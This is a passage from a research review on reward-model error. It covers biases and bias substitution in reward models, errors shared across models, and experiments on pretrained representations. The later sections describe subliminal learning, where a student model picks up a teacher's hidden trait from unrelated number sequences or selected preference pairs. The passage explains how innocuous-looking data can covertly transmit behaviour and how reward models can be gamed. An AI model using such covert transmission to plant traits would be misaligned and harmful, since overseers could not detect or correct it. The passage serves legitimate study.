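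Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This may reflect quality rather than bias, since text typical of a good model may be better. For text typical of Llama 2 7B, the three Skywork models gave lower scores, AllenAI's was neutral and DeBERTa gave higher scores. The Skywork model built on Llama penalised this text most, so here the training pipeline seems to have mattered more than the model family.

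Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained seven models from five families, with 350 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same preference data. The data were legal advice from Reddit, with upvotes serving as preferences. They then added a short phrase such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of otherwise identical answers. An unbiased model would score each version higher half the time. The Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored the woman's version higher than the man's about 90% of the time.

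All seven models had a strong prefix bias. Averaged over the gender comparisons, they chose the favoured version between 86% and 98% of the time. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models learned the bias from the data. The averages do not fully support this, because they ignore direction, so a model that favoured men would look the same as one that favoured women. They also include comparisons with answers that have no prefix, so a general preference for personal openings would raise them. Even if all seven models favour the same gender, the experiment cannot show whether the bias came from the dataset or is common to all language models, because every base model was trained on the same dataset. Kumar and colleagues did reduce the bias by adding modified examples to the training data, but this could work even if the original data did not cause the bias.

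### What happens when one shortcut is penalised

Directly correcting a bias learned from preference data can reduce that bias but move optimisation onto a correlated feature, with no gain in true quality. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen and call it bias substitution.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B with reinforcement learning against the Skywork reward model built on Llama, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. Each row of the table averages four training runs.

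| Penalty per 100 tokens | Answer length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Accuracy on open trivia questions | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 points | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 points | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the language model became more confident and less accurate on open questions. RLHF without the penalty had neither effect. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

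A simple calculation shows how a penalty on one feature can move another. Suppose that length and confidence both follow bell curves in the original language model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Hedging takes words, so let their correlation be −0.5. The reward model wrongly gives one point per unit of each. With λ = 1, where λ is the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal RLHF solution shifts the average of each feature by

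(points for that feature) + (correlation) × (points for the other feature).

Length and confidence both rise by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the developer removes the points for length, length falls to 0.5 below its original average and confidence rises to 1 above its own. The reward for confidence has not changed, but the reward for length no longer lowers confidence. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.3, removing the points for length lowers accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations.

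The experiment fits this account but does not establish it. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused either change. Training a model to write less might reduce its accuracy directly. They also used only one reward model, one language model and one set of training prompts.

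Which feature moves depends on how features occur together in the language model's answers, so testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss the change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably tell a successful correction from a substitution, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. The method cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of answers. Among answers to the same prompt, which best-of-n compares, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

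Length is also linked to sycophancy. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although it had no clear effect of that kind in the training experiment.

When several shortcuts predict the labels, removing one leaves the others available. Changing the pretrained model could have a similar effect. For example, a developer might try to fix a length bias by switching to a model that represents length weakly, but end up with overconfident answers because the new model represents confidence strongly.

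### The same wrong answers from different developers

Some shared failures may come from what pretrained language models have in common. If they all learn the same false claim in pretraining, reward models built from them may all give high scores to answers that repeat it. The error would then come from the pretrained model, but switching to another one would not remove it.

Kim and others (2025) and Goel and others (2025) found that models from different developers choose the same wrong answer more often than their error rates predict. Kim and others report that when two models both answered a question from one leaderboard incorrectly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

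Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, counted how often four strong models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) all gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but it happened on 3% of the graduate science questions in GPQA and 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

Shared misconceptions are a better explanation for the MMLU-Pro figure than Liu's, which is that the test's ten-option format forces wrong answers to coincide. Four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times, and GPQA has fewer options but far fewer shared errors. Mistakes in the answer key or the grading may also contribute, since the models' most common answer was right on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which is surprisingly low for models this strong.

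Researchers have suggested several causes for these shared errors. Developers train on overlapping web text, so their models can learn the same errors. They also use similar architectures and training methods, and often train on the same preference datasets or on text written by one another's models. Models may also converge as they become more capable, and both 2025 studies report that more capable models make more similar errors. Part of that trend may be a selection effect, because misleading questions and questions with faulty answer keys make up a larger share of the questions that strong models still get wrong.

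Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to find models that fail differently. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. Texts that share patterns compress better together. They adjusted the measure for length and the mix of characters, then used it to predict shared wrong answers on ten other benchmarks.

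Models whose texts had less in common shared fewer wrong answers on every benchmark, even when the researchers held accuracy and similarity of meaning fixed. The average correlation was only −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups. So choosing models carefully can remove some shared errors, but most remain. These studies tested models that answer questions, and reward models built from them may not share errors to the same degree.

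### Why agreement cannot reveal a common error

An ensemble's members may agree on an answer because it is good or because they all make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab give formulas that relate disagreement to error. Suppose that J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and that none of them scores a whole prompt higher or lower than the others do. The error of their average score has variance

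σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J],

and their expected disagreement, the variance of their scores around the average, is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

The table applies this to five models with σ² = 1. Its last column gives Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how much the ensemble overrates, on average, the answer it picks from 64 candidates, assuming the errors are normally distributed.

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement | Error variance of the average | Limit on overrating, best of 64 |
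|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.3 points |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.2 points |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.8 points |

As the models' errors become more alike, the models disagree less and their average becomes less accurate. A developer who treated low disagreement as a sign of reliability would most trust the ensemble whose errors are most alike. Adding models helps little. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, five models reduce error only as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of models can do better than two independent ones.

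In each row, disagreement and the error of the average add up to σ², the variance of a single model's error. We could therefore calculate the error of the average from the disagreement if we knew σ², but measuring σ² requires knowing the correct scores for the answers.

Agreement can still be useful where other evidence shows that errors rarely coincide. Four models that agree on a competition maths problem are probably right, because there are many possible wrong answers and the models seldom give the same one. But Liu needed an answer key to establish this, and there is no key for most of the answers that reward models score.

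### Crossing checkpoints with preference data

Comparing the reward models' scores with trusted labels, such as careful human judgements, shows how large their shared error is and which features they wrongly reward, but not where the error came from.

To find the source, researchers can train reward models from several checkpoints on each of several preference datasets. The error formula then becomes

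error = b₀ + t_d + u_p + w_pd + run error.

Here b₀ is the part all the models share, t_d is the part that comes with preference dataset d, u_p is the part that comes with checkpoint p, and w_pd appears only when that checkpoint and that dataset are combined. An experiment with one preference dataset cannot separate t_d from b₀, so both count as common error.

Suppose that dataset 1 teaches one failure and checkpoint A carries another. Two checkpoints and two datasets are enough to tell them apart.

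| | Preference dataset 1 | Preference dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | Taught failure and inherited failure | Inherited failure only |
| Checkpoint B | Taught failure only | Neither |

Researchers can distinguish failures taught by the preference data from those inherited from the pretrained model by training reward models on each combination of pretrained model and preference dataset. A taught failure recurs when the dataset stays the same and the pretrained model changes, while an inherited one recurs when the pretrained model stays the same and the dataset changes. Each combination needs several fine-tuning seeds, because an accident of one run could look like either. Since one bias can replace another (bias substitution), researchers should also measure several features for every combination, preferably on answers from language models trained against each reward model.

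If a failure appears in all four combinations of pretrained model and dataset, its cause is still unclear, because both datasets may teach it or all language models may have it. Researchers could add a third dataset whose labels clearly penalise the failure, but if the failure then disappeared, that would show only that data can remove it.

Some failures need both a particular checkpoint and a particular dataset. In the earlier length and quality example, checkpoint A's model rewarded length more than checkpoint B's did, but neither would have rewarded it if half the pairs had been counterexamples. The ordinary pairs do not rule out length as a shortcut, and the checkpoint determines how much the reward model uses it.

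The closest existing experiment is Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma reward models. The source of the preferences made little difference to the gap in agency and communion between the two, as we would expect if the failure were inherited from the pretrained model.

For several other biases, Fein and colleagues tested reward models with Skywork's training on both Llama and Qwen, but with AllenAI's training only on Llama. Agreement with wrong suggestions differs by 7 points between the two Skywork models and by 28 points between the two Llama models. For the effect of long solutions, the differences are 6 and 17 points. Both biases therefore seem to depend more on training than on the base model.

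On maths questions, position bias instead shifts more with the base (17 points) than with the training (6 points), but this pattern doesn't hold on the other question sets. The base also seems to affect how well a reward model matches stated confidence to correctness. When the models chose between labels of low, medium and high confidence, their choices correlated with the correctness of the answer at 0.35 and 0.27 for the two Llama models, and at 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen models.

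These comparisons use one finished model for each combination of pretrained model and training, and AllenAI's training differs from Skywork's in more than its preference data. They also lack a Qwen model with AllenAI's training. If such a model also gave in to users more than half the time, the training would be the likely cause. If it resisted them as well as Skywork's Qwen model does, the cause would be the combination of AllenAI's training with Llama.

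## Experiments that change the pretrained representation, 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing checkpoints that already differ. Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the pretraining seed of T5, but a new seed changes every weight in the checkpoint, so their comparison can't isolate which property of the checkpoint is responsible. Lovering and colleagues' correlations with extractability have the same limitation.

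An intervention changes one property and keeps the others as constant as possible. If a model generalises badly after fine-tuning but does better when researchers replace its representation with another model's, the original representation is a likely cause of the poor generalisation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park ran experiments of this kind on their 278 small transformers, which differed only in pretraining seed.

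### A map learned from distances

The transformers were pretrained on text that identifies 5,175 cities only by codes. The text contains seven kinds of statement, all geometric, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. It never gives a city's coordinates, although half of the examples introduce invented places with stated positions. A model needs something like a map to predict the numbers well, and Yang and Park reconstructed one from the activations of the fifth of the model's six layers.

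The fine-tuning task is to find the angle between two lines, one from a first city to a second and the other from a third to a fourth. An answer within 10 degrees of the true angle counts as correct. In the fine-tuning data, the four cities in each question are either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixes cities from the two groups.

Suppose a model has a separate map for each group, and the map of the rest of the world is turned by 40 degrees relative to the map of the Americas. Each fine-tuning question involves only one map, and turning a map doesn't change the angle between two lines drawn on it, so the model can answer every question correctly. But if one line is in Brazil and the other in India, its answer will be off by 40 degrees.

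The 278 models finished pretraining with losses within 5% of one another, yet their accuracy on mixed questions after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park counted anything above 0.205 as generalisation, and only 62 models exceeded that. When they fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss, accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

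In the grid of seven pretrained models with 14 fine-tuning runs each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in accuracy. Yang and Park chose those seven to include very good and very bad models, which inflates the figure. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models with ten runs each, the share was 73.6%, still about twice what Sellam and colleagues' results imply for BERT on MNLI.

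Yang and Park took ten pretraining seeds and paired the starting weights of each with the data order of every other. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting weights (r = 0.02). The results suggest that a good representation depends on the combination of starting weights and data order, though each pairing had only one pretraining run.

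### Supplying the true coordinates

In the first intervention, Yang and Park gave models each city's true coordinates throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. A learned linear function turned the coordinates into 128 numbers, which they added to the model's activations at the end of the city's code in every layer after the first. Average accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

The added numbers helped because their geometry was correct, not just because they gave each city a clear label. As a control, Yang and Park shuffled the coordinates, so that each city always came with the same wrong position. Accuracy on mixed questions stayed at 0.17, although the models still got 87% of held-out questions within a group right.

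This shows that a correct representation is enough for good generalisation. But the models also received the coordinates while answering the test questions, and without them they fell to chance or below. The representation was supplied to them, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary model fails because its own representation is poor.

### Copying one model's representation into another

The second intervention used only representations that models had learned for themselves. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. It usually copies the teacher's outputs, but representation distillation copies its internal activations. Yang and Park used one of their three best models as the teacher and continued pretraining a poor model with an extra term in its loss:

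‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ_T)‖².

Here h(x; θ) is the student's fifth-layer activation on text x, and h(x; θ_T) is the teacher's. This stage used ordinary pretraining text with no questions about angles. They then fine-tuned the student on the angle task and kept the extra term in the loss. The table gives accuracy on mixed questions for two poor models.

| Treatment | First poor model | Second poor model |
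|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Copy the teacher's outputs, then fine-tune | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The same, with five times the weight on copying | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Copy the representation, then fine-tune with no extra term | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copy the representation, then penalise drift from the student's own recent state | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Copy the representation and keep copying during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

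Copying outputs made the students' predictions more like the teacher's, reducing the KL divergence between student and teacher from 0.060 to 0.026 for the first student and from 0.095 to 0.021 for the second. But the students' accuracy on mixed questions didn't improve, so two models can make nearly the same predictions on pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn from fine-tuning. This is also underspecification, but here the researchers changed the hidden difference directly and the behaviour changed with it.

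In the table, neither model passed 0.205 unless the teacher's representation stayed in the loss during fine-tuning. The successful treatment therefore changed the fine-tuning as well as the checkpoint, which makes it weaker evidence about the effect of the checkpoint alone.

Yang and Park also copied 274 teachers, one at a time, into the same poor model. Every teacher raised the model's score at least a little, so some of the gain didn't require a good teacher. The gain was larger for teachers that generalised better when a penalty limited changes to their representation during fine-tuning (r = 0.70). In a smaller set of trials, it was not larger for teachers that did better after ordinary fine-tuning (r = −0.21). Yang and Park's explanation is that the result of ordinary fine-tuning also depends on how much it reshapes the representation.

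In this small world, representation distillation could even supply something that pretraining had left out. Yang and Park pretrained some models on text that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. None of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised to mixed questions. They then trained the models on the missing relations, but none of the 25 runs that followed passed the threshold. Copying the representation of a model trained on both groups together raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32, while copying its outputs left accuracy at 0.08.

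### The models that moved furthest

Across 276 of the models, Yang and Park found that the more a model's weights changed during fine-tuning, the worse it generalised (r = −0.40). The correlation was still −0.30 among models that had fully fitted the fine-tuning data. In the layers that build the map, the better models changed 5 to 15% less than typical ones, while the last layer and the output head changed by similar amounts in good and bad models.

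The poor models did learn the fine-tuning task. Across all the models, median accuracy on held-out questions within a group was 0.89. Yang and Park think the poor models fitted the within-group questions by reshaping their representations in ways that didn't carry over to mixed questions. Kumar and colleagues describe a similar feature distortion, but their checkpoint started with good features.

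To test this explanation, they penalised changes to the fifth layer's activations during fine-tuning. Accuracy within a group ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the models that could still learn the task tended to be those that generalised to mixed questions (r = 0.67, versus 0.51 under ordinary fine-tuning). In another test, they held four models close to their original representations. Two improved to between 0.30 and 0.40, and the other two, both from the worst group, stayed near chance.

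So a poor checkpoint limited these models whether they moved far from it or stayed close to it. For reward models, this means a large change in the weights is not evidence that a model is free of the checkpoint's errors. The penalty might also help diagnose unreliable models, since a model that can fit the preferences only by greatly changing its representation may be untrustworthy. Yang and Park found that in-distribution accuracy under the penalty was a very good indicator of which models generalised, and it required no out-of-distribution data.

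### The same intervention in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia language models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, each available with ten pretraining seeds. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The fine-tuning text gave the city each person lives in and the country each city belongs to. For 240 of the people, it also included the question of which country the person lives in, with the answer. They then tested the model on the same question about the other 160 people, so it had to combine two facts it had learned separately.

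After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger. The worst of the smaller models scored 0.222. Yang and Park raised its score to 0.403 by copying the tenth layer (of 12) of a strong seed. When they instead penalised changes to that layer, the model scored 0.256, which is a fairer baseline than 0.222 because copying also restrains the representation. All four runs with copying beat all four control runs.

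Copying also worked at 410 million parameters, but only in deep layers and with a small weight on the copying term. At layers 20 and 22 of 24, it raised one student's score from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and the other's from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. At layer 16 it did little more than the control. One of the two teachers had scored 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, about as badly as the worst seed, yet its representation helped both students. As in the city experiment, a checkpoint's score after ordinary fine-tuning poorly predicted the quality of its representation.

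### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the city experiment, copying outputs failed when the teacher and the student came from different pretraining seeds. But in 2025, Cloud and others reported that a language model that starts from the same weights as its teacher can pick up a trait from the teacher's outputs, even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

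Their main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which researchers can no longer fine-tune. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the version with open models. They told a teacher model in its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a properly formatted list of numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student, the same model without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the teacher's sequences and asked it to name its favourite animal. They fine-tuned a control student on numbers the model had written without that prompt.

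*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models named cats in an experiment with a cat-loving teacher based on Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B named cats in 3.1% of its answers. The control student named them in 2.9%, and the student taught by the cat-loving teacher named them in 91.1%.

The numbers carry no obvious sign of the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the sequences of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance. They confirmed the general effect in Qwen, but not for every animal. After training on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers, Qwen named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

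### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and others also proved a theorem about why this happens, which Zhang and Chen (2026) outline in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, starting from weights that the student shares. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the student's outputs on the training inputs change with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

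δ = ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

δ·Δ = η‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the direction the teacher moved, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that made it like owls more, the student's step will make it like owls more too, or at worst leave its liking unchanged.

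A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why the teacher and student must start from the same base. The number output is a + b in base 1 and b − a in base 2. In both bases, the liking for owls is a, and both weights start at zero. Training a teacher to like owls raises its a by 1, which raises the number output by 1 in base 1 and lowers it by 1 in base 2. Each student then adjusts its weights by gradient descent until its number output matches the teacher's. The table gives the student's liking for owls after this training.

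| | Teacher from base 1 | Teacher from base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student from base 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Student from base 2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Numbers and owls have no natural connection, but each base model happens to connect them in its own way. A student gains the trait only if it connects them in the same way as its teacher, which is another effect of the tangent kernel.

The theorem holds only if the two models start from the same or nearly the same weights, the teacher has not moved far from them, and its change affects the outputs that the student copies. It also covers only the student's first training step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts beyond that step, using small networks that classify handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits, while the student learned only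 to match three extra teacher outputs, which stood for no digit, on images of random noise. The student then classified real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

At 78% of training steps, the student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but the effect built up over many steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the gradient that pointed towards better digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the small alignment caused the transfer.

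Li and colleagues ran a similar digit test and changed the starting weights. The student's accuracy was 75.16% when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.52% when it didn't. This gap may overstate what the second student failed to learn, because training never adjusted the output weights used to classify digits. A student whose output weights were unrelated to the teacher's would fail even if its hidden layer separated the digits.

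In language models, a single direction may carry most of the trait. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Resetting the student's activations along that vector removed more than half of the trait. They also tested transfer between models. Adding Qwen's own vector to Qwen made it better at predicting numbers generated by a trait-prompted Qwen, but adding the vector for the same trait to OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting them. Blank and colleagues conclude that transfer fails between models because they represent concepts differently.

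### A dispute about low-rank training

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA and disappears when training can change every weight. They also found that it can depend on the system prompt. After fine-tuning with one system prompt, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt but in only 1% under Qwen's default.

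*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation for the role of LoRA. How strongly a student picks up the trait seems to depend on how tightly training restricts changes to the model, and LoRA is one way to restrict them. With about 26,000 number sequences, a student named cats 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with the most restricted form of LoRA. Penalties on the size of the weight changes also strengthened the trait in less restricted LoRA students. Full fine-tuning could also transmit the trait but needed far more data.

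Staying near the checkpoint can therefore strengthen some inherited effects. This is another reason to repeat Christian and colleagues' LoRA comparison of Llama and Gemma with full fine-tuning, although a preference for agency differs from a trait hidden in number sequences.

### What the step to reward models assumes

Neither Yang and Park nor Cloud and others tested reward models. The city results apply to reward models only if the errors reward models get from their checkpoint also come from how it arranges its features. The city task has exact labels and one correct geometry, whereas preference labels are noisy and can cause errors themselves. Yang and Park's largest model had 410 million parameters, and differences between seeds might matter less in the much larger checkpoints that developers use. Yang and Park's interventions kept the pretrained output layer, which a reward model replaces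 with a new head.

Subliminal learning is further from ordinary reward-model training, because it needs a teacher that started from the same weights as the student. A reward model that learns from human choices has no such teacher, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem could become relevant when a language model supplies the preference labels and the reward model starts from the same checkpoint as that language model. Even then, a label records only which of two answers the teacher preferred, which is much less information than a full sequence of numbers.

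Hidden effects in preference data may not require a shared checkpoint. Aden-Ali and others (2026) took an existing preference dataset and kept the pairs in which a system prompt most increased a teacher's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. The selected pairs looked unrelated to the prompt, but language models trained on them with DPO behaved as the prompt described. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this worked even when the student and teacher were different models. If reward models respond the same way, changing the checkpoint would not remove this kind of bias, because it would come from the preference dataset.

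Researchers could use the T5 checkpoints that Eisenstein and colleagues released to test directly whether the representation causes checkpoint error in reward models too. The checkpoints share an architecture and a vocabulary, so researchers could copy the representation of one into another, then train reward models from both on the same preferences. If the second model overrated the same answers as the first, the representation would be a cause of the error.
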